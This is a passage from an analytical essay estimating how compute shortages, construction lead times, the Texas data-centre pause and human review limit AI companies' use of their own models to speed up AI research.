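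They then repeated the calculation using the number of near-frontier experiments instead of computing power, because each experiment needed more computing power as models grew. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises. With the larger of the two standard errors they report, 0.42, the data can't rule out the manufacturing figure of 0.7 either.

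The data therefore support almost any view. The second result is especially fragile because Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute. They acknowledge that this assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. If Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI is right, the assumed ratio was also badly wrong for 2024.

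Later work has not settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the evidence inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour in research but deliberately omits the experiment bottleneck. A developer could get better evidence by randomly giving some teams more researchers and others more computing power, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

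A company has some reason to use agents at almost every value of r, since even at r = −2 it can gain up to 40% if the agents need few chips. A shortage of experiment compute therefore limits the benefit of adoption much more than it delays adoption.

### How long it takes to build more

Chipmaking and construction are the parts of the AI industry most exposed to the kinds of physical and regulatory delays that taxi fleets and ports face. AI can shorten the design work and help plan the rest, but companies still have to wait for equipment such as turbines to arrive, for concrete to set and for someone to approve the site.

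Epoch AI estimates, using figures from mid-2025, that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the wait, though it allows that the added time may be only four months. A developer can rent a few thousand processors within days, but it needs about half a year to buy tens of thousands and one to two years to build a data centre for hundreds of thousands. At some scale, its demand exceeds what existing chip factories can make. Upgrading a factory takes about two years, mostly because the machines take 12 to 18 months to deliver, and a new leading-edge factory takes four to five years.

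| Project | Time from decision or start of work | Over two years? |
|---|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of AI processors | About six months | No |
| Large data centre | One to two years; 122 days for xAI's Colossus | No |
| Very large data centre, about a gigawatt or more | One to three years; four to five for Meta's Hyperion | Sometimes |
| Large power plant | Two to three years | Usually |
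| Upgrade of a chip factory | About two years | Borderline |
| New leading-edge chip factory | Four to five years | Yes |
| Micron's memory plant in Idaho | Nearly five years | Yes |
| Grid connection in northern Virginia | Up to seven years | Yes, at worst |

The last two rows don't come from Epoch AI. AI processors need fast memory beside them, and three companies make most of it. One of them, SK Hynix, said in October 2025 that it had sold everything it could produce in 2026. Another, Micron, broke ground on its Idaho plant in September 2022 and in December 2025 expected the first output in mid-2027. Northern Virginia has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, and the utility Dominion Energy said in 2024 that the largest new sites there might wait up to seven years for power.

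Developers can get more chips without waiting out a five-year lead time, because factories that companies planned in 2022 are supplying chips now and data centres open one building at a time. By September 2026, about two years after construction began, Oracle had received six of the eight buildings on the campus it uses for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). Long lead times cause a delay if demand grows faster than companies expected when they placed their orders. That could happen if agents suddenly became useful for ten times as much research, because a factory begun this year wouldn't be finished before about 2030, however much companies spent.

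Epoch AI describes a second way in which lead times slow growth. Nobody knows what the next tenfold increase in computing power will earn, so investors prefer to pay for one step and see what it earns before deciding on the next. They learned quickly when each step took six months to build, but they have to wait much longer when it takes three years. OpenAI's stock of computing equipment was worth about $15 billion and was growing 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI calculated that the stock would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030 if that trend continued, but expected this around 2035 with longer lead times.

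That would be a five-year delay, well over the two-year threshold, but it applies to the growth of computing power rather than to the use of AI. A company whose computing power grew more slowly would still run its agents on the chips it had. The slowdown is also a forecast, and the 2026 estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year gives no sign that it has started. xAI finished Colossus in a fraction of the usual time, which suggests that a company in a hurry can shorten some of these waits. Shortening the wait for a chip factory would be much harder, because only one company makes the most advanced lithography machines.

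### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to join the state's main grid, and told regulators to connect no new ones until the audit was complete. The grid operator, ERCOT, suspended its first joint study of large users and stopped approving the start-up of data centres that use 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres.

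Permits resumed on 16 November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had resumed grid approvals. Some reports had treated the freeze as over. ERCOT's reports on the audit were due on 10 December, and the state's utility commission planned to discuss them a week later.

The pause was less drastic than the size of the queue suggests. Developers had requested 474 gigawatts for more than 1,800 projects, over five times the most that the Texas grid has ever supplied at once. Many of these projects will never be built. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it put 204 projects with 66 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 373 projects with 302 gigawatts from the study. Developers could also avoid the pause by building outside ERCOT's territory or supplying their own power, as Jacobs explains in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center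 projects*. Work at Abilene continued.

This counts here as a regulatory delay because an official could end it with a signature. It had lasted about four months by early December. Its future depends on the new governor, Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in November and takes office in January. She promised to keep data-centre projects on hold until the legislature passes stricter laws, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. If lawmakers act in their 2027 session, which ends around the start of June, the grid pause will have lasted about ten months. If they don't, their next regular session begins in January 2029, 29 months after Abbott's order, though she could call a special session sooner.

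Even a 29-month pause in Texas would not delay the whole industry by 29 months, since companies would build in other states or generate their own electricity. A pause would matter more if other places also imposed one. New York already has a statewide moratorium, according to Jacobs, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Hostility to data centres could therefore slow AI companies more than their own staff's distrust of AI does.

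### Does cheaper inference make up for the shortage?

More efficient inference, the running of a trained model, lets the same chips run more agents. OpenAI says that its engineers, with much help from GPT-5.6 itself, cut the cost of serving the model by 20% by improving low-level code. A separate change made generating text more than 15% more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the same chips produce about 44% more text.

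Efficiency gains of 44% are useful, but OpenAI's internal use of agents, measured in tokens, grew about 22-fold in six months. The gains account for very little of that growth, so most of the extra computing power must have come from new chips or been moved from other uses.

Prices for a fixed level of ability fall faster. OpenAI charges half as much for Terra, the middle model of the GPT-5.6 family, as for GPT-5.5, and says that it performs as well. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of matching a given score had fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Companies can cut prices by accepting smaller profits, but most of such a large drop must reflect lower costs.

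Whether this removes the shortage depends on the work. Suppose a developer wants agents to repair routine faults, which today's models can already do, but has chips for only a tenth of the job. If the computing needed for each repair halves every year and the developer's stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, it will have enough for the whole job in about 15 months. For the newest uses, though, staff tend to spend the computing they save on better models and longer tasks. The most powerful setting of GPT-5.6 runs four agents at once by default, and uses more tokens to get a better or faster result. A developer may therefore be short of chips for its best agents every year, even if the shortage for any particular task is brief.

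Cheaper inference helps experiments less, because many of them involve training a model. It still frees some chips for experiments and lowers the cost of tests that consist mainly of running a model. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the computing power behind leading training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, faster than the 3.3-fold growth in the total stock of chips. If researchers need experiments nearly as large as these runs, the number they can run will fall each year, even as agents become cheap enough for everyone in the company to use.

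## Human review and the work AI cannot yet do

A company with enough chips to give every researcher a team of agents still needs people to decide what the agents should work on and to check what they produce. AI can therefore spread through a company within months while its output rises much less. This gap could limit what AI companies gain from their own models, though laws, reluctant staff and equipment shortages don't cause it.

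### Why the remaining work matters so much

Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, and AI can do eight hours of it ten times as fast. The AI's part now takes 48 minutes and the person's part still takes two hours, so the whole job takes 2.8 hours and goes about 3.6 times as fast. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI can do 80% of a ten-hour task, the work can go at most five times as fast, because two hours of human work remain even if the AI finishes its part instantly. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

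| Share of the work AI does | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

At a share of 80%, making the AI another ten times faster adds only about a third to the overall speed, while raising the share to 95% instead nearly doubles it. Time spent checking the AI's work also reduces the gain. With an extra hour of review, the job in the example takes 3.8 hours and the speed-up falls to 2.6 times.

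p is a share of working time before AI arrived, so the fact that Claude writes over 80% of the merged code at Anthropic doesn't mean p is 0.8 there. The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, one step after another. In practice they start a second task while an agent is busy with the first, and they take on more of the tasks that AI does well.

### Twice the code changes, with less human review

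*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a business-software company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. In June 2025 its chief technology officer gave them twelve months to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a batch of code changes that a programmer submits for checking before it joins the shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

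The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase would have happened without AI. A study by He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Its main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

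Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI, and doubled only after about nine months. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Human review did not keep up, and the company coped mainly by letting more pull requests skip it, not by getting reviewers to work faster. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with comments from people fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

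This did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss faults nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually well placed to benefit, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in newer code but by only about 12% in code written before 2022, and the latter estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

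AI developers' public code shows a similar change in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public projects of 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI. That gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI most rather than how reviewers treat AI-written code. Among contributors who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use. Companies may review their private code more carefully.

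### From code to released software

A merged change is still not a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI privately.

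With all three kinds of tool, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases (the packaged versions that users install) by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues say the gains shrink because people still have to review, combine and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. If the two had equal weight at a given stage, even unlimited AI output would raise that stage's output by only about 26%.

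Counting releases may understate the gain, because a release can contain more than it used to. Data from four app marketplaces suggest the understatement isn't large. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four marketplaces. This may be partly because customers take time to find new apps. That delay matters less to an AI company whose researchers write tools for themselves, but the researchers still have to check that an experiment ran correctly and decide what to do with the result.

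### METR's measurements since 2025

In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. The AI tools in the trial were much weaker than current agents.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), AI reduced task time by 18% for developers who had taken part in the original trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

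METR considers the new results unreliable and thinks the real gain is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off others. Developers' reluctance to work without AI is a sign of adoption, but it makes AI's effect on their output much harder to measure.

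Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's own estimates. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, even though the display isn't worth a week's work. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had misjudged AI's effect on their work in 2025.

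Estimates from work records have the same weakness. METR (2026) also analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff, using an AI model to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the real gain. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its estimates for the code behind OpenAI's Codex agent, noting that some of that code might have been too expensive to write by hand.

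### Two research projects that agents couldn't complete

Software engineering has tests that show whether code runs, but open-ended research often has nothing comparable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to describe and control a language model's personality. The other was how to detect that a model for tables of data is receiving data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI use and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

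The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Most of the researchers' collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' early ideas resembled the original authors' starting ideas, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak tests. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000, although its own reviewers had repeatedly rejected its work.

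A second run of one project, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, had many of the same problems, so the choice of model or software probably doesn't explain the failure. But two projects are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. The team includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who have long been sceptical of rapid self-improvement, and the paper acknowledges that such views could have influenced the study. The study shows what two capable systems failed to do in the summer of 2026. Developers have since released stronger models, and the result could change within a few model generations.

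OpenAI's agents also need help with shorter tasks. Help Net Security reported that humans intervened in more than half of successful four- to eight-hour tasks. That figure leaves out tasks that failed even with help, and it doesn't measure how much work the interventions took. Approving access to a file takes a minute, whereas noticing that an agent has misunderstood an experiment might take an afternoon. Even a one-minute question can delay work overnight if the agent asks it after everyone has gone home.

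### How much faster is Anthropic's research?

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold increase in Anthropic's merged code per engineer means for research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. His simplest model treats research output as a combination of code and everything else a researcher produces. If code grows M-fold and the rest stays constant, output grows by

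U = M^β

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, each researcher achieves about 2.8 times as much.

Amdahl's law gives a maximum speedup of 2 for the same share, because it assumes that the other half of the work must still be done in full. In Kwa's model, extra code can partly replace other work, for example when a researcher runs five variants of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. He argues that researchers wouldn't produce eight times as much code unless most of it were worth their time.

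They might, though, if the code were longer than necessary, or if writing it had become fun. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Correcting for this lowers Kwa's estimate to around 2. His preferred figure is about 2.5. The GitHub data are a reason for more caution. If the square-root rule held there, 17 times as many lines would mean about four times the output, but releases rose only 1.3-fold. Releases aren't the same as research value, but the difference is large.

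Raising researchers' output also doesn't speed up a company's overall progress proportionally, because progress depends on experiment compute too. Kwa uses researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the overall pace grows with researcher output to the power of 0.55. On that assumption, 2.8 times the output per researcher makes AI progress about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take 3.5 times the output.

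This fits what Anthropic reported in the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, which said the acceleration was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the company's pace of progress and was concentrated in engineering, not research judgement. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI almost twice as fast as before, which suggests that the company has since come closer to a doubling. If so, an eightfold increase in code came with less than a twofold increase in progress.

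### Slow adoption or missing capability?

Two things could explain why output has risen so much less than use. One is an adoption lag, in which AI could already do far more but companies are slow to reorganise their work and review around it. The other is that AI can do many of the tasks in a researcher's job but not the whole job, in which case there is not yet an AI researcher for companies to adopt.

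A study by He and colleagues offers some support for slow reorganisation. Developers who had used AI more gained more from it than their co-workers did in the same month, when everyone had access to the same models. This suggests that people need time to learn to use the tools, although productive developers may simply use AI more. The difference between old and new code also supports slow reorganisation, because a company can rewrite or reorganise old code if the gain is large enough.

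The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues supports the other explanation. The agents failed even though they didn't have to fit into an existing organisation or wait for a manager's approval, and had money and computing power to spare. Reorganising a company would not have given them better judgement about which experiments mattered.

It is harder to tell whether human review reflects a delay in adopting AI or a limit on what AI can do. Two people interviewed by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues said that for some complex or niche tasks, writing the code from scratch was faster than checking the AI's version line by line and debugging it. If tests can't show whether the work is right and only a person can tell, AI can't yet do the whole job, so the time spent on review isn't an adoption lag. It becomes one if AI reviewers catch as many errors as people do and the company still insists on human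 review.

For coding, slow reorganisation probably explains a good part of the gap, but reorganising doesn't take long. The company that He and colleagues studied reached its target in ten months, and the tools improved during that time, so reorganisation alone accounts for less than ten months. Davidson's definition of a task that AI can "readily" perform already allows a year for such changes. For research, missing capability explains the gap better so far. Neither explanation implies a two-year delay in using AI that already works.

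### Evidence that could settle the question

A company could test whether model capability limits its output by keeping some teams on the same model for six months while they continued to reorganise their work. If those teams' output kept rising, the model had been capable of more than they were getting from it. If output rose only in teams with newer models, capability was the limit. He and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of reorganisation from those of new models, because AI use at the company they studied climbed steeply just as new models came out. When they tested their method on a made-up release in August 2025, a month with no real release, it found as large an effect as for the real ones.

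OpenAI could learn a lot by recording why people intervene in its agents' work. Requests for permission or missing files would point to poor organisation, and corrections to the agents' reasoning would point to a lack of capability. Companies could also let a random selection of low-risk changes skip human review, then compare the number of faults over the following year with the number in similar changes that were reviewed. If the unreviewed changes did no worse, reviewing them would be an unnecessary delay.

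Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models. If agents start to produce research that the original authors would accept, that date will roughly mark when the capability arrived, and any lag in adoption can be measured from it. Chan and colleagues propose keeping records of researchers' time. These would then show whether companies had handed the work to agents or whether researchers were still designing the same experiments themselves.

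### Could review alone cause a two-year delay?

Review could delay the use of AI for longer if agents became able to run whole research projects but companies took years to trust them. Suppose a company will stop reviewing such projects only when it is 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 goes badly wrong. It would need about 3,000 projects in a row without a serious failure. At 100 projects a month, that would take 30 months, and a new model might force the company to start again. If the company accepted one failure in 100, it would need only about 300 projects, which would take three months.

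For most experiments, companies can tolerate a fairly high failure rate. The stricter standard makes sense for projects such as changes to how a model learns, where one unnoticed mistake could make every later model less safe. Even for these projects, the company could use agents throughout the 30 months if people checked the results.

Companies may not wait for that much evidence. At the company He and colleagues studied, human review became less common within months of the push to use more AI, before anyone had shown that AI review was as good. AI developers face stronger competition, so they too may review less rather than accept a long delay.

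## What a delay would do to the pace of AI development

A bank that adopts an AI system two years late loses two years of benefit from that system. An AI company that did the same would also get its next system later, because it could have used the first one to develop the second. How much later depends on how much AI speeds up AI research.

### From automated tasks to faster research

Davidson calculates the boost in two steps. If AI takes over half of the tasks in AI research, the people who did them can move to the other half, which then gets twice as much human work. Research goes twice as fast if AI keeps up on its own half. When AI automates a share x of the tasks, this first step multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − x).

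A company can also run many copies of an AI system, so the automated tasks may get far more work than people could ever have given them. The extra work helps only as far as it can make up for scarce human work on the remaining tasks. Davidson's best guess is that unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks would multiply the pace by another four, or eight in all. The boost then lies between

1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^3

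Automating 20% of the tasks would make research between 1.25 and about 2 times as fast, and automating 75% would make it between 4 and 64 times as fast. The lower figures match Amdahl's law for AI that works instantly. The upper figures depend on an exponent of three, which is much less certain because Davidson based it on evidence he calls only weakly relevant.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guesses that the speed-up is about 1.3 times when AI has automated 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, and 1.8 times when it has automated 40%. Both guesses are near the bottom of the range. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its AI almost twice as fast as before. That would mean AI does nearly half of the research tasks under the lower formula, or about a fifth under the upper one.

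In Davidson's simulations, automation shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, from about 12 years to about five with his best-guess inputs. The 12-year figure assumes that only human investment drives progress, which he compares to a world where people use AI only for demonstrations. AI companies alone could not cause the full seven-year difference by refusing to use their own models, because AI in the simulations also improves chips and raises economic output, which pays for larger training runs.

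A factor of 2.5 matters even next to boosts of 4 or 64, because the large boosts come late, when AI does most of the research, and the work then goes so quickly that they don't last long. If the automated share rose evenly from nothing to 100% over the remaining research, the lower formula would halve the total time and the upper one would cut it to a quarter. Most of that time would be spent on the early stages, when AI helps least.

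### Five years with and without a lag

Suppose AI could do none of the tasks in AI research until now, but can do 20% of them in the first year, 35% in the second, 50% in the third, 65% in the fourth and 80% in the fifth. These shares are invented, but they make it possible to compare lags. The table uses the lower formula to give each year's pace of research as a multiple of the old pace.

| Year | Share AI could do | Pace with immediate use | Pace with a one-year lag | Pace with a two-year lag |
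|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 35% | 1.54 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 50% | 2 | 1.54 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 65% | 2.86 | 2 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 80% | 5 | 2.86 | 2 |
| Total, in years of progress at the old pace | | 12.6 | 8.6 | 6.8 |

A company that uses each AI capability as soon as it is available makes 12.6 years of progress in five years. A one-year lag removes four of those years, and a second year of lag removes almost two more. With a five-year lag, the company makes 5.0 years of progress, the same as it would have made without AI.

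The first months of lag reduce progress the most because they take away time with the most capable AI. Each month of lag, up to a year, removes four months of progress. A company with a three-month lag, roughly what the leading developers seem to need to adopt new coding capabilities, would still get 11.6 years of progress.

Under the upper formula, immediate use would give about 162 years of progress, compared with 38 for a one-year lag and 16 for a two-year lag. The 162 is not a literal forecast, since it assumes unlimited AI labour. But the comparison shows that a lag reduces progress more, even proportionally, if AI can make up for scarce human work.

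A single interruption can reduce progress much less than a lag that applies to every new capability. If a ban kept AI out of research for the first two years and the company then used everything available, its pace would jump from 1 to 2 when the ban ended, and it would get 11.9 years of progress on the lower formula. If the ban came in the last two years instead, it would get only 6.8 years. A pause in the use of AI therefore sets a company back more when AI does most of the research than when it does little, so companies will probably find each later pause harder to accept.

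### What the illustration leaves out

The totals measure research effort more than improvement, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Davidson estimates that doubling cumulative spending on AI software research makes the software about 2.4 times as efficient. A company that does 12.6 years of work in five uses up the easier ideas sooner, so its advantage over a company with a lag is smaller than it appears from the totals.

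A shortage of computing power for experiments could also cap the pace. If research could go at most four times as fast, as in one of the cases considered for chips, the fifth year with immediate use would bring four years of progress instead of five. With this cap, the two-year lag would set the same company back less, because its pace with the lag never gets that high.

Leaving out later capabilities has the opposite effect. In the table, AI able to do 80% of the tasks arrives at the start of the fifth year whatever the company does. But if research produces that AI, a company that does research more slowly gets it later.

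Suppose a lag in using AI also delays the arrival of better AI, because each new level takes as much research as it would if the company used AI immediately. With a two-year lag, the company then makes 6.4 years of progress in five years, only slightly less than the 6.8 in the table. But AI that can do 80% of the tasks arrives after 5.6 years instead of four, and the company starts using it after 7.6 years, which is 3.6 years later than with immediate use. The truth probably lies between this case and the table's, because some new capabilities come from larger training runs and don't require faster research.

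### Two years at the current rate of progress

Anthropic estimates that AI's time horizon doubles every four months. At that rate, a two-year lag amounts to six doublings, a 64-fold difference. If the best agents could complete tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, a company two years behind would have agents limited to tasks that take that person about 15 minutes. At the rate METR measured for 2019 to 2025, a doubling every seven months, the company's agents could complete tasks of about an hour and a half.

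A 64-fold longer time horizon doesn't make research 64 times as fast. A company might also delay only trusting agents with whole projects, while using the newest model for smaller tasks as soon as it is available. Still, a given lag sets a company back more when the trend is faster. One company could hardly remain at the frontier if all its uses of AI were two years behind, so a lag that long would probably have to affect the whole industry.

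### Can the feedback loop sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no further growth in staff or computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires better AI to raise research output fast enough to offset the fact that improvements get harder to find.

One analysis measures AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort, which includes people and computing power, have each tripled every year. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points if the computing power used for training stays the same. To keep up the pace without more people or chips, each seven-point gain would have to triple research effort. That means each point would have to increase research effort by about 15%, and progress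 would accelerate only if the real figure were higher.

Their rough estimate of the real figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high. Even at 9%, seven more points would not quite double research effort, so progress would slow unless the company kept adding people and chips.

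The 9% is an average since early 2025, and the gain per point has probably been rising. The threshold is also uncertain, because estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about threefold to tenfold a year. If the tenfold estimate is right and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

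A fixed adoption lag would lengthen each round of the feedback loop between AI capability and research output. It would not change the threshold, because each gain in capability would still raise research output eventually. A law that kept people in charge of some research tasks could do more, by holding the gain in research output per point of capability below 15% for as long as the law lasted.

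The loop could also weaken without any delay. If a piece of software already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. AI might quickly exhaust such improvements, and further progress would then depend on problems where it helps less. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". A company that adopted AI late would get the same spurt later, and might lose little in the long run.

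### Revenue from slower industries

Better AI also brings in revenue, which pays for chips and data that improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to be slower than the research loop. The economic loop matters because some improvements to algorithms help only in larger training runs, so a developer with excellent AI researchers may still need to buy more computing power. If hospitals, banks and factories adopt AI slowly, the developer could run short of money to buy it.

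Anthropic's revenue shows little sign of this. It rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, though the half-year figures are probably unaudited, as is usual for interim figures in a prospectus. Over roughly the same period, the share of American businesses using AI grew much more slowly, from about 17% to 25% in the year to November.

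Revenue can grow this fast because Anthropic charges most customers by how much they use its models, so a few heavy users can bring in more than thousands of light ones. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that five customers brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. About 250 customers each generated at least $10 million over the year to September. Anthropic could lose more revenue if one of its largest customers left than if many small hospitals took a long time to adopt AI.

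Anthropic's revenue growth may not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that it slowed in the third quarter, though he expects it has since picked up. Anthropic has also grown unusually fast. Cunningham and colleagues put typical revenue growth among AI companies at about threefold a year, and a company growing at that rate is less able to absorb disappointing sales.

### How long could investors fill the gap?

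Cunningham and colleagues point out that outside investors supply most of the money AI companies spend. Developers therefore do not have to pay for everything out of sales. In Davidson's model, investment can also rise before many customers have adopted AI, because impressive demonstrations attract investors.

Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Financial Express. Its operating costs in the first half of the year were about $17 billion, more than half of it for computing and infrastructure. At that rate, its cash would last almost four years without any revenue. Its operating loss was only $693 million. The net loss of $80.7 billion in the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, overstates how fast the company is spending, because about $72 billion of it was an accounting charge that arose when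 Anthropic became more valuable.

Anthropic's future costs are a bigger problem. Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion in commitments by the company to buy computing power, about six times the cash it had in June. Anthropic can meet them only if its revenue keeps rising fast or investors provide much more money.

Investors have become more cautious. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) describes a worldwide sell-off in technology shares as investors doubted that spending on data centres and chips would bring fast returns. Some valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in late October, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. But money was still available. Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX had agreed a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers.

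Slow adoption elsewhere could therefore hold AI companies back if it convinced investors that the returns would come too late. If growth in the world's stock of AI computing power fell from 3.3-fold to twofold a year, an elevenfold increase would take about three years and five months instead of two years. A collapse in investment could cause a delay of more than two years, but it would affect new capabilities more than the use of existing ones.

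### Selling models or improving them

Some developers may prefer improving their models to selling them, as Davidson's post suggests. Slow demand would make that choice easier, because chips that nobody rents can run experiments or agents for the company's own staff. In the short run, slow adoption in other industries might speed up AI research. Later, the lost revenue would leave developers with fewer new chips.

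Anthropic's prospectus suggests that this preference is already part of its strategy. Mowshowitz reads the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A company with this plan has reason to adopt AI quickly in its own work, even if its customers take years to catch up. But it needs revenue from those customers to fund the plan, so it can't ignore them for long unless investors are willing to wait.

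### Data from use

Customers also supply data. If they allow it, a developer can learn from their use where an AI model fails and train the next one to do better. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) includes this effect in an economic model of two rival economies. Better AI leads to wider use, which produces data that improve the AI further. An early lead can keep growing through this loop even if AI does not speed up its own research.

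In the simplest version of his model, where neither hardware nor capital holds anyone back, the lead grows if

βρ > λ₁λ₂

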